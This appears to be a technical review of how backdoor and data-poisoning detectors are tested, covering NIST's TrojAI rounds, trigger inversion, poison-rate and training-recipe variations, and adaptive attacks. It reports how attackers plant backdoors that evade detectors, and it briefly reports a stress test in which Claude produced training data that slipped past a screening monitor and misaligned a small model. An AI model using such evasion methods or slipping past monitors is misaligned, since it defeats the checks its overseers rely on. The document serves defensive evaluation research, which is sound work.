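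Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and uploaded it. NIST's system copied the container to a virtual machine, disconnected the machine from the network and ran the detector on the secret models. For each model, the detector had to output the probability of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST withheld the test models from the teams because people could have examined them by hand, and the programme wanted automatic detectors. Research code often works only when its author is there to supervise it, so NIST also provided a second server with a few public models, on which teams could debug their containers.

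The programme produced 27 datasets with 19,264 models in total. Two were for testing backdoor removal, and the rest were for testing detection. The table lists some of the detection rounds.

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 48 | 480 | 480 |
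| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detection | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| April 2024 | Language model | 12 | 12 | none |
| October 2024 | Language model that follows instructions | 11 | 136 | none |

The organisers published fewer training models in later rounds to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from a few examples.

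### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

The early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to how much probability it gave to the wrong answer. If p is the stated probability of a backdoor, then

loss = −ln(p) for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

A detector's score is its average loss, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. The organisers considered an early round beaten once a detector scored below half of that, about 0.345.

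Cross-entropy heavily penalises even one overconfident mistake. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored adds a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and put much effort into adjusting their probabilities. In a round on PDF malware classifiers, one team submitted a detector that gave every model either 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's detectors separated backdoored from clean models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but its cross-entropy was 0.244.

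The organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main score. It depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so teams no longer gained from adjustments that left the ranking unchanged. But ROC-AUC doesn't require a team to commit to an alarm threshold and, as with MalConv, a detector with a high score can still fail at low false positive rates.

### Old detectors on new rounds

The second, third and fourth rounds all used image classifiers, so the organisers could run the detectors from each round on the models from the other two. Most detectors that did well did so only on models from their own round. One of the best in the third round, from the team ARM-UCSD, did poorly on models from both the second and the fourth.

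The team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did better. The table summarises its results, which Reese and colleagues present as colour maps of cross-entropy without exact figures.

| Detectors built for | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 (August 2020) | Good | Slightly useful | Poor |
| Round 3 (December 2020) | Several good | Good | None good |
| Round 4 (February 2021) | Some good | Some reasonable | Good |

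Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, because the team's detectors worked on more rounds over time. But the improvement is all in the lower left of the table, where newer detectors are tested on older models. By the fourth round, the team had already received training models from the second and third. The upper right, where older detectors are tested on newer models, resembles a time split, and results there range from slight to poor.

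Some of the failures may be less serious than they look, because cross-entropy penalizes a detector for overconfident probabilities even when it ranks unfamiliar models correctly. Comparing detectors by ROC-AUC as well could have separated poor ranking from overconfidence.

The organisers also tried to run earlier detectors on the image classifiers from September 2022, but the detectors could not load these newer models because PyTorch, the software library both relied on, had changed. Anyone who freezes a detector for a long test therefore needs a way to convert later models into a format the old software can read.

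### Did the secret test set wear out?

To measure overfitting, the organisers compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of the fourth round. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the secret ones. For example, three submissions in a row from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on both secret sets, and it beat the round.

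Test scores were not clearly better than holdout scores, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. But this check covered only one round, and the published graphs cover only three teams. Results from other rounds suggest that test scores somewhat overstated how well the detectors worked. The table gives the cross-entropy of the best single detector on each test set and of an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several detectors. It omits round 3 because Reese and colleagues do not list the best detector's holdout score for that round.

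| Round | Best detector, test | Same detector, holdout | Ensemble, test | Ensemble, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.303 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.221 |
| 2, images | 0.324 | 0.389 | 0.267 | 0.716 |
| 4, images | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.212 | 0.247 |
| 5, sentiment | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| 6, sentiment | 0.255 | 0.296 | 0.166 | 0.343 |
| 7, names in text | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.226 | 0.221 |
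| 8, question answering | 0.307 | 0.436 | 0.253 | 0.483 |
| 9, three language tasks | 0.326 | 0.391 | 0.330 | 0.487 |

The average loss of the best detectors rises from 0.298 on the test sets to 0.335 on the holdout sets. Some rise is likely whenever a tester picks the winner by its test score, because the winner has usually been a little lucky. In round 8, all four detectors that ranked in the top five on both sets did worse on the holdout set, so luck is probably not the whole explanation, and the holdout models may have been harder.

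The ensembles changed much more. The one in the table uses a linear regression that gives many of the detectors no weight, and the organisers also tried one with a more complex method. One of the two ensembles came first on the test set in all nine rounds, as expected, because the organisers had fitted both to the test set's answers. On the holdout sets, which were new to the ensembles, one of them came first in only five rounds. In round 2, the regression ensemble did worse than a detector that always outputs 0.5.

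An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. In these rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Good detectors will agree on many models because they are right, so these figures overstate how often they fail together. Even so, a second detector may not catch what the first one missed. Another study in the programme found that ensembles of detectors from several teams did better than ensembles from a single team.

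### Backdoors that often fail

The organisers released a backdoored model only if its backdoor worked well. In the question-answering round of August 2023, the model's answers to triggered questions had to match the attacker's target with an F1 score above 0.75. In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger in a model needed an attack success rate above 95%. An attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor, for instance when thousands of people use the model and the trigger has to work on only a few of them.

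Reese and colleagues therefore tested detectors on models that the organisers had left out because their backdoors were too weak. In the question-answering round, most of these backdoors had F1 scores between 0.1 and 0.4. The organisers reran every submission up to March 2024 on these models. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so the detectors had evidently learned to recognise weak backdoors too.

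In the language-model round, by contrast, four teams had detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test set, but their scores varied widely on models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did about as well as guessing. This second test had only 12 backdoored models, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the ROC-AUC by 0.08. The original test set was also small, with just 12 models.

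The weak backdoors may not be the only cause. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* says the leftover models may be poorly trained and unfit for their intended purpose. The organisers kept only those that still did well on clean data, but these models may have differed from the released ones in other ways. A better-controlled experiment would plant the same backdoor at several strengths in otherwise identical models.

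The triggers in the April 2024 round were fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", followed by a fixed response. After training, a model given "mercury" would complete the phrase, so a detector could recover the trigger from its first word. The organisers then developed backdoors that change the content of a reply without fixing its wording. One made the model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. In the October 2024 round, no submitted detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. That round also used different models, so the new type of backdoor may explain only part of the drop from 1.0.

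### Training settings that change the result

Models in the same round differed in dozens of settings, including the number of classes, the learning rate and the form of the trigger. To find out which settings mattered, the organisers fitted a decision tree to the correct and incorrect answers of each of the better detectors from each round. They then estimated how much each setting shifted the tree's accuracy.

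Detectors' accuracy usually depended little on which well-known architecture or source dataset a model used, and often depended more on how the model had been trained. In the object-detection round of August 2022, detectors correctly classified 94% of models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but only 75% of those trained for longer. In the image round of September 2022, accuracy was 87% for models with more than 15 classes and 76% for those with fewer.

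Some triggers were much harder to detect than one would expect from the average score, and an attacker who knew the results would choose them. In the round that combined three language tasks, the 25 detectors selected for analysis had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88. Yet among models that label names in text, they recognised only 32% of those with one type of phrase trigger. The round had only about 17 such models, but in an earlier round, detectors recognised 47% of the 48 models with a certain single-word trigger.

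The effects were not always consistent. Backdoored image classifiers were harder to detect in February 2021 if their accuracy was lower, but in September 2022 if it was higher. Two analyses of the April 2021 sentiment round also gave different results for adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small malicious changes in its inputs. The decision trees showed almost no effect, while a separate causal analysis linked adversarial training to the best detector's performance. The causal analysis used only backdoored models and one submission, which may explain the difference.

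The number of possible combinations makes such disagreements hard to settle. For the February 2021 round, the organisers estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million models, and they had analysed around 300. A random sample of 300 can give a decent estimate of average performance, however many combinations exist, but it is much less useful for finding weak spots. If a detector fails on 1% of the combinations, the sample will include only about three of them, and the organisers may take those failures for ordinary misses.

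### Natural backdoors and false alarms

Clean models sometimes behave as if they had backdoors. A model that has seen cows mainly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan. Trigger inversion is especially likely to produce false positives here, because a natural shortcut can force a particular answer just as a planted trigger does.

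False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Many came from models that made consistent mistakes, and teams had to write filters to remove these alarms. The organisers also trained their models to be accurate and resistant to adversarial inputs, so that natural weaknesses would be easier to tell apart from planted ones. This made the test a fairer measure of backdoor detection, but it may also have made false alarms rarer than they would be among ordinary downloaded models, many of which are trained less carefully.

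Reese and colleagues write that the programme overcame the problem with statistical methods and by attacking clean models with patches. But they also list natural vulnerabilities and false positives among the questions that need more research, and the second assessment seems closer to the evidence. Part of the difficulty is that an alarm about a natural backdoor is false if the builders claim their detector finds tampering, but correct if they claim it finds weaknesses an attacker could use. A test should score natural backdoors separately so that readers can apply either definition of an error.

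### How close the rounds came to future attacks

Within a round, the same process produced the training, test and holdout models. Secrecy prevented cheating and tuning, but each round still tested detectors only on known kinds of attack.

The Android round of November 2023 shows how much the published examples can help. The organisers wanted a difficult round, so they first tried existing detection methods on their planned attacks. The best method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 against one type of attack. The teams then received 120 labelled models, and one team's three best detectors averaged 0.998. A defender facing a future attack would not have such examples.

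The sequence of rounds comes closer to a time split, because each round brought new tasks, models or triggers. But teams rebuilt their detectors on each round's training set, so the leaderboard mostly measured how well the teams could adapt. The main exception is the comparison of the three early image rounds, which covers only about half a year. The organisers could have learned more by running every old detector on each new round before publishing any of that round's training models.

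The organisers also chose all the attacks. They made the attacks harder when detectors did too well, but they were not trying to defeat a particular team's detector. Their choices may not match those of real attackers. The test would have been more convincing if a group independent of the organisers had been free to invent its own backdoors.

TrojAI kept the models secret, but a 2024 competition at the SaTML machine learning conference gave competitors the model and kept some of the triggers secret. The model was an image classifier with 16 backdoors, and the organisers revealed the triggers for 12 of them. The competitors' methods had to produce pictures of the triggers, and 100 people then tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options.

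The four secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The known triggers already included a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut, so the secret ones were new examples of a familiar type. Members of the TrojAI test team developed FEUD, the method that came second overall. With FEUD, 88% of people recognised the sandwich and 85% the fork, but only 3% recognised the apple, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. Because results varied this much between known triggers of one type, four secret triggers are too few to show whether a method does worse on triggers its builders have not seen.

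## Changing how known attacks are planted

Collecting future attacks takes years. In the meantime, a tester can take attacks that the detector's builders already know and plant them differently, for instance with less poison or in another kind of network. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors of backdoored models this way. In one setting, a detector caught 80% of the backdoored models trained in the usual way, but only 7% of those trained for much longer at a higher learning rate.

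A failure like this can refute a broad claim. If builders say their detector finds backdoors in language models, and it misses a familiar one because the attacker changed the learning rate, the claim is false. Passing the test is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the detector may still miss a new attack family.

### What to vary and how far

| What to change | What the change tests | A reasonable range |
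|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | Whether the detector works only when there is a lot of poison, or only when there is little | 0%, the usual 1% and 5%, and extremes such as 0.5% and 20% |
| Training intensity | Whether the detector works only if the model has learned the backdoor to the usual degree | From the gentlest training that makes the backdoor work to training that continues long afterwards |
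| Dataset | Whether the detector's settings suit only one kind of data | Small and large images, many classes and as few as two |
| Architecture | Whether the detector depends on one network design | Shallow and deep networks, convolutional networks and transformers |
| Trigger type | Whether the detector recognises only one form of trigger | Patches, overlays and warping, with wrong and correct labels |
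| Trigger strength at use | Whether a run-time detector works only on strong triggers | Down to the weakest trigger that still works |
| Number of backdoors | Whether the detector assumes a single attack | From one backdoor to backdoors in most classes |

The poison rates in the table come from experiments by Abad and colleagues. They chose 1% and 5% because defence papers use those rates most often, added 0.5% and 20% as extremes, and included 0% to find out what each defence does to a clean model. Some attacks can't reach the higher rates. In a clean-label attack, all the poison has to come from the target class, so the rate can't exceed 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that each make up 1% of the data.

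The range should end where the attack stops being useful to an attacker, because the backdoor rarely works or the model does badly on clean data. Testers should set the minimum attack success rate in advance and keep it fairly low, since some TrojAI detectors did worse on backdoors that often fail.

An attacker can also change the trigger after planting the backdoor. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a full-strength trigger, then used the trigger at 70% strength. The attack success rate fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%, but the ROC-AUC of Scale-Up, a detector of triggered inputs, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Testing this variation takes little compute because it doesn't require training another model.

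Changing the settings doesn't help much if the method of planting the attack is unrealistic. The online post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that researchers usually plant backdoors in language models by fine-tuning them with little compute, and that anyone is unlikely to deploy the resulting models. Testers can partly meet this objection by also planting some backdoors during pretraining, as Souly and colleagues did.

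Testing every combination of settings takes a lot of compute. Four poison rates, three training intensities, three datasets, four architectures and five triggers make 720 combinations. Changing one setting at a time from a common baseline requires only 15. The tester can then combine the values that reduced detection most. Each combination needs many models, because a detector that catches 10 out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

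### Training harder or more gently than usual

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors. DBS and PICCOLO use trigger inversion, and the third, Meta Classifier, uses weight analysis. It computes five statistics for each layer of a model, such as the average and the largest weight, and passes them to a random forest. The team had trained this forest on 100 models, half of them backdoored, using TrojAI's usual settings.

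PICCOLO, DBS and Meta Classifier all did reasonably well on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's ninth round. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models, with a false positive rate of 4%. DBS and Meta Classifier each detected 69%, with false positive rates of 17% and zero, respectively.

The team then planted its own backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a language model from 2019, while fine-tuning it to classify film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) or hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The three training recipes were as follows:

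| Recipe | Poison rate | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Apart from the 200 passes, these settings are just outside the usual range. TrojAI's language models had poison rates from 1% to 10% and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004. The backdoors remained useful to an attacker. Under every recipe, the average ASR was at least 74%, and accuracy on clean text stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's.

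The next table gives the true positive rates, averaged over the three triggers.

| Detector and dataset | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, HSOL | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| PICCOLO, HSOL | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Meta Classifier, HSOL | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| DBS, SST-2 | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| PICCOLO, SST-2 | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Meta Classifier, SST-2 | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Conservative training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Aggressive training also did so in 12, though not all the same ones. Sometimes the change made detection easier. PICCOLO caught 5% of moderately trained SST-2 models with the word trigger but 93% of aggressively trained ones. A tester who tries only conservative or only aggressive training, or uses only one dataset, could therefore misjudge a detector.

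These figures do not include false positive rates for clean HSOL and SST-2 models, so Meta Classifier's 100% is hard to judge. The comparison across each row is still fair, because the clean models don't depend on how the attacker trains the backdoored ones.

Trigger inversion searches for text that makes the loss small, where the loss measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer. The team explains the method's failures in terms of this loss. With the sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training, so a search could reach the trigger without detecting it. After aggressive training, there was almost no gradient for the search to follow in a wide area around the trigger. Meta Classifier failed because aggressive training changed the weights so much that their statistics no longer resembled those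 of any model the classifier was trained on.

The pattern mostly held in other models. On Llama 3.2 1B, a newer and larger language model, an adapted version of Meta Classifier caught 77% of moderately trained models, 17% of conservatively trained ones and 7% of aggressively trained ones. In a clean-label version of the attack on RoBERTa-Base, with a poison rate of 10% throughout, DBS caught 70%, 30% and 0% of these groups, respectively. RoBERTa-Large was a partial exception, since DBS caught slightly more of the aggressively trained models (47%) than of the moderately trained ones (44%).

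The conservative recipe lowers the poison rate and the learning rate together, so the main results can't show which matters more. The experiment also assumes that the attacker trains the model, since someone who only supplies poisoned data can't control the learning rate or the length of training. But the defender might happen to choose unusual values, and a detector should work then too.

### Why attackers cannot simply use less poison

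An attacker who lowers the poison rate to avoid detection may end up with a backdoor that the defender can easily remove. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) call this under-poisoning in *Pick your Poison*. Over-poisoning produces a backdoor that survives repair but is easier to detect.

They measure both sides of the trade-off for an attacker who can poison at most m images. Detectability is a detector's ROC-AUC on a balanced set of clean and backdoored models. Robustness is the attack success rate that remains after the defender tries to repair the model. A tester can plot both against m and look for values of m at which the detector does badly and the backdoor survives repair. If a detector misses many models trained on 50 poisoned images, but a routine repair makes those backdoors useless, the misses matter little to a defender who repairs every model.

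Lukas and Kerschbaum used the trade-off to build a detector and a repair method. Together, these stopped all the existing poisoning attacks in their tests and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. The repair method needed trusted images equal to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet (about 30,000 images).

The trade-off can hold even though aggressive training often made backdoors harder to detect. Yan and colleagues kept the poison rate at 3% and changed how the model trained on the poisoned data, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do. Lukas and Kerschbaum likewise found that attackers who control the model's parameters can make backdoors that are both harder to detect and harder to remove. Testers should therefore not assume that the trade-off limits someone who distributes a finished model.

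### New datasets and architectures

Neural Cleanse shows how a detector can fail because of something as basic as the number of classes. Once it has found a change for each class, it computes how unusual the smallest one is:

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Neural Cleanse flags a model if the index exceeds 2. With only two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, whether or not it has a backdoor, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) points out.

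They also tried Neural Cleanse on four large architectures and two datasets, with one clean and one backdoored model for each combination. The trigger was a small patch of the kind Neural Cleanse is meant to find, and it activated the backdoor almost every time. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight combinations. In two others it flagged the clean model as well as the backdoored one, and in the remaining five it flagged neither. The gap between the clean and backdoored models' scores shrank as the networks got deeper.

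One pair of models per combination is little evidence. Lukas and Kerschbaum report almost the opposite, that Neural Cleanse often fails on smaller models and succeeds on larger ones. But their larger models also used a different dataset, with bigger images, and measuring the effect of architecture requires keeping the dataset the same.

Abad and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They used three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), four architectures and five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus). They tested 16 defences and treated three of them (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN) as detectors of backdoored models.

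The team poisoned ten models and checked whether the three detectors identified them. The detectors found working BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several architectures but missed working Narcissus backdoors. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures. Unicorn could not process MNIST's grey images without modification. Narcissus and AdvDoor rarely worked on MNIST, so the detectors' misses there are little evidence of how well they work. A test on ten poisoned models can reveal a kind of attack the detectors tend to miss, but it is too small to measure their detection rate precisely.

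Most of the other 13 defences try to stop a model from learning the backdoor or to remove it afterwards. The team scored all 13 by the remaining ASR and by accuracy on clean images. Some of them detect poisoned examples or triggered inputs as part of their method, but these scores are not TPRs or FPRs.

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which tries to select clean examples before training, kept the ASR at 1% or less and accuracy high (roughly 66% to 80%) in all four architectures, but it ruined the models on CIFAR-100. The table gives CIFAR-100 averages for Metasift and three other defences.

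| Defence | ASR at 0.5% poison | ASR at 5% | ASR at 20% | Clean accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8% | 48% | 68% | 13% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41% | 80% | 95% | 69% |
| NAD | 32% | 21% | 25% | 68% |
| Trap and Replace | 27% | 18% | 18% | 55% |

NAD was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but it severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K. PDB also did well on the two smaller datasets but failed completely on ImageNet-1K. Performance also depended on the model's architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the average attack success rate to about 7% in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% in ViT-B/16, a transformer.

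The attack success rate (ASR) after defence was much higher at 20% poison than at 0.5% for Metasift and Spectral Signatures, but slightly lower for NAD and Trap and Replace. Part of these differences may come from the attacks, which can be weaker with less poison. A tester should therefore report each attack's ASR both with and without the defence.

Repeating a run can also change the result. The team ran BadNets ten times on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture and a poison rate of 0.5%. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied a lot between runs for more than half of them. A single run per setting is therefore not enough to tell whether a change in dataset or architecture caused a different result.

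Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings, and they write that this probably understated what several of them can do. The caveat matters most for failures like Metasift's, because a defender would notice an accuracy of 13% at once, even without suspecting an attack, and could change the settings or drop the method, but would get no such warning of a missed backdoor. Testers can allow for the effect of default settings by letting builders adjust a detector on clean data from the new dataset, without seeing the attacks, and by reporting results with and without the adjustment.

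### Several backdoors at once

A dataset collected from the web may contain poison from several attackers, but most tests plant only one attack. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) planted up to seven attacks in the same training set, each at its full poison rate. The attacks included patches, overlays, Narcissus and a trigger that changes a single pixel. The models learned all the backdoors, and their accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

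Some attacks worked better alongside others. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the single-pixel attack failed on its own but had an ASR above 90% when other attacks were present. A tester who discards an attack because it doesn't work alone could therefore miss a real threat.

Neural Cleanse again shows why a detector might fail. Suppose that a model has ten classes and one backdoor. The smallest change for the attacked class has a size of 20, and the sizes for the other nine are 90, 94, 97, 99, 101, 103, 106, 110 and 115. The median is 100 and the MAD is 6, so

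anomaly index = 80 / (1.4826 × 6) = 9.0

and Neural Cleanse flags the model. Now suppose that attackers have planted backdoors in six of the classes, with sizes of 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23, and that the four clean classes have sizes of 97, 100, 103 and 106. The median falls to 22.5 and the MAD to 4, so

anomaly index = 4.5 / (1.4826 × 4) = 0.76

and the model passes, although it has six backdoors instead of one. With four backdoors of this size, Neural Cleanse would still have flagged it. The range for this test should therefore extend to backdoors in more than half of the classes.

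Alex and colleagues tested eight existing defences, including Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering, and their own new defence, BaDLoss. BaDLoss trains a model briefly and records each training example's loss over time. It then removes the examples whose loss curves differ most from those of 250 examples known to be clean. Using the whole curve helps with attacks such as Narcissus, whose examples on CIFAR-10 had higher loss than clean ones until about the tenth pass through the data, and lower loss afterwards.

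The table gives the average ASR after each defence was applied. It does not show how many poisoned examples each defence detected.

| Dataset | Existing defences, average | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63% | 8% |
| GTSRB | 75% | 10% |
| Imagenette | 42% | 19% |

The best existing defence on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures, still let three of the attacks through completely. Causal backdoor defence could achieve a low attack success rate, but it severely reduced accuracy. The researchers tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and ran them unchanged on the other two datasets, which makes the comparison fairer, although they designed BaDLoss for this situation. Before blaming a defence's failure on the number of attacks, a tester needs to check that the defence stops each attack on its own.

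### When the average hides the worst case

A single average over all these settings can hide the attacks a detector usually misses. On HSOL, DBS caught an average of 63% of backdoored models over the nine combinations of trigger and training recipe. But its detection rate ranged from 100% for some models with the word trigger to 7% for aggressively trained models with the sentence-structure trigger, and an attacker can use that last combination every time.

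*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about targeted attacks, which use no trigger. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model misclassifies one particular image, and researchers usually report the average ASR over randomly chosen images. Xu and colleagues tried to get each of 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the other nine classes, with eight attempts per case. The average ASR was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 cases succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

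They found that a tester can predict which images are easy targets without running any attack, by training clean models and recording how often they classify the image correctly:

EPA = (1 / MN) × number of correct classifications

EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy, M is the number of training runs, and N is the number of passes through the data in each run. For CIFAR-10, the team used 100 runs of 40 passes. Images with a low EPA, which the clean models often misclassified during training, were easier to poison. The average attack success rate was 93.83% for low-EPA images, but as low as 47.28% for high-EPA images with certain target classes.

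The worst-case images depend on the purpose of the test. Xu and colleagues would judge an attack by the hardest images, because an attacker may need to change the model's answer for one particular image and can't switch to an easier one. Defenders should worry most about the easiest images. A filter that removes part of the poison might protect the hard images but leave the easy ones exposed, so its tests should include plenty of images with a low EPA.

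Xu and colleagues left out backdoors because their difficulty depends mainly on the trigger, not the image. The equivalent for a backdoor detector is to report its lowest TPR across triggers and training settings alongside the average. The lowest result is usually partly due to chance, so the tester should train new models with the trigger and settings that produced it and report the detector's TPR on those models.

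## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A time split measures how well a detector handles later attacks, but the people who designed those attacks may not have known about the detector. An attacker who does know about it can study how it works and keep changing the backdoor until the detector misses it. Measuring how well the detector withstands this requires someone to try to defeat it. Many of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed did not address attackers who know the detector.

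Most methods for testing a detector against an attacker who knows it come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that an unpoisoned model misclassifies them. Researchers built detectors for these too, and learned early that attackers who knew how a detector worked could usually get around it.

### Three levels of knowledge

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial examples against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The last column of the table gives their definitions of these levels, adapted to poisoning detectors.

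| Knowledge | What the attacker knows | Equivalent for a poisoning detector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, not even that a detector exists | A standard attack with its usual settings |
| Limited | The method and how the builders trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | The attacker has read the paper and can build a similar detector |
| Perfect | Everything, including the parameters | The attacker has a copy of the detector and its threshold |

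The zero-knowledge test comes first, because a detector that misses attackers who don't know about it will also miss those who do. The perfect-knowledge test comes next. If attackers with perfect knowledge fail, those with less knowledge should fail too. The limited-knowledge test is informative only if the detector passes the first test and fails the second. In that case, it shows whether keeping the detector's parameters secret helps.

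Even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their builders had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack than the builders had. All ten failed against attackers with perfect knowledge of the detector.

### How defences have fared since

Several later tests had similar outcomes:

- Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, found that defences relying on separate groups of poisoned and clean examples inside the model performed poorly against attacks designed with that assumption in mind.
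- The poison in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) survived all eleven of the data-level defences that the team tried, which act on the training data before the model learns from it.
- Researchers who tailored their attacks to twelve defences against malicious prompts for language models got past most of them over 90% of the time, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.
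- In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had the AI model Claude write training data that passed a screening monitor and still made a small research model misaligned, and with enough attempts it succeeded.

Only the first two outcomes concern defences against data poisoning by an outside attacker. The monitor in the Anthropic test resembled those the company uses in production, where such monitors are only one of several defences. Published results may also exaggerate how often defences fail, because a team that can't break a defence has less to publish.

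Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) partly avoided that problem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by reporting on every defence they had initially selected. They chose thirteen from leading machine learning conferences and got around all of them, even though the researchers who proposed the defences had already run adaptive tests on almost all of them.

Beating the defences didn't require new techniques, because the original tests had often reused a successful attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

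### Running the test

The following procedure adapts the advice from this research to poisoning detectors.

1. Freeze the detector and its threshold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the builders then change the detector, the attackers must get a chance to study the new version.
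2. Write down the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without such limits, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attack that exceeds the limits may still be worth reporting, but it doesn't refute the claim.
3. Set the minimum ASR and clean accuracy that a successful attack must achieve.
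4. Give the detector to people who did not build it, along with its code, its parameters and a simple command that runs all of it on one item.
5. Let them work until the budget runs out, changing their approach as they learn from failures.
6. Report the best result at each level of knowledge, the time, computing power and queries spent, and the approaches that failed.

**Access and budget.** The testers also have to set how many times the attacker can query the detector. Suppose a detector of backdoored models has a TPR of 90% and its misses are independent. An attacker who can check 22 models before releasing one has a 90% chance that at least one will pass, since 1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup> = 0.90. At a TPR of 99%, the attacker would need to check 230 models for the same chance. These figures assume that the attacker learns nothing from each failure, so a skilled attacker should need fewer tries.

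Evading a detector is easy if the backdoor doesn't have to work, so an attack counts as successful only if the model passes the detector and its backdoor still works. Suppose testers make 50 backdoored models and 30 pass the detector, but only 12 of those 30 reach the minimum attack success rate (ASR). The detector missed 60% of the models, but only 24% of the attacks succeeded.

**The best attack for each case.** *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends trying many attacks and counting only the most successful one for each image. The same reasoning applies to models. If three attacks each evade a detector on four of twelve network designs, with no overlap, their average success rate is 33%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each design can evade it on all twelve.

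**Independent testers.** Builders can run a first adaptive test themselves. Carlini and colleagues advise them to switch completely to trying to show that the detector fails, which is hard after months of trying to make it work. Independent testers avoid this problem, but they need the code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because they couldn't get the code, even after asking for it. In a separate 2018 evaluation, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing their security.

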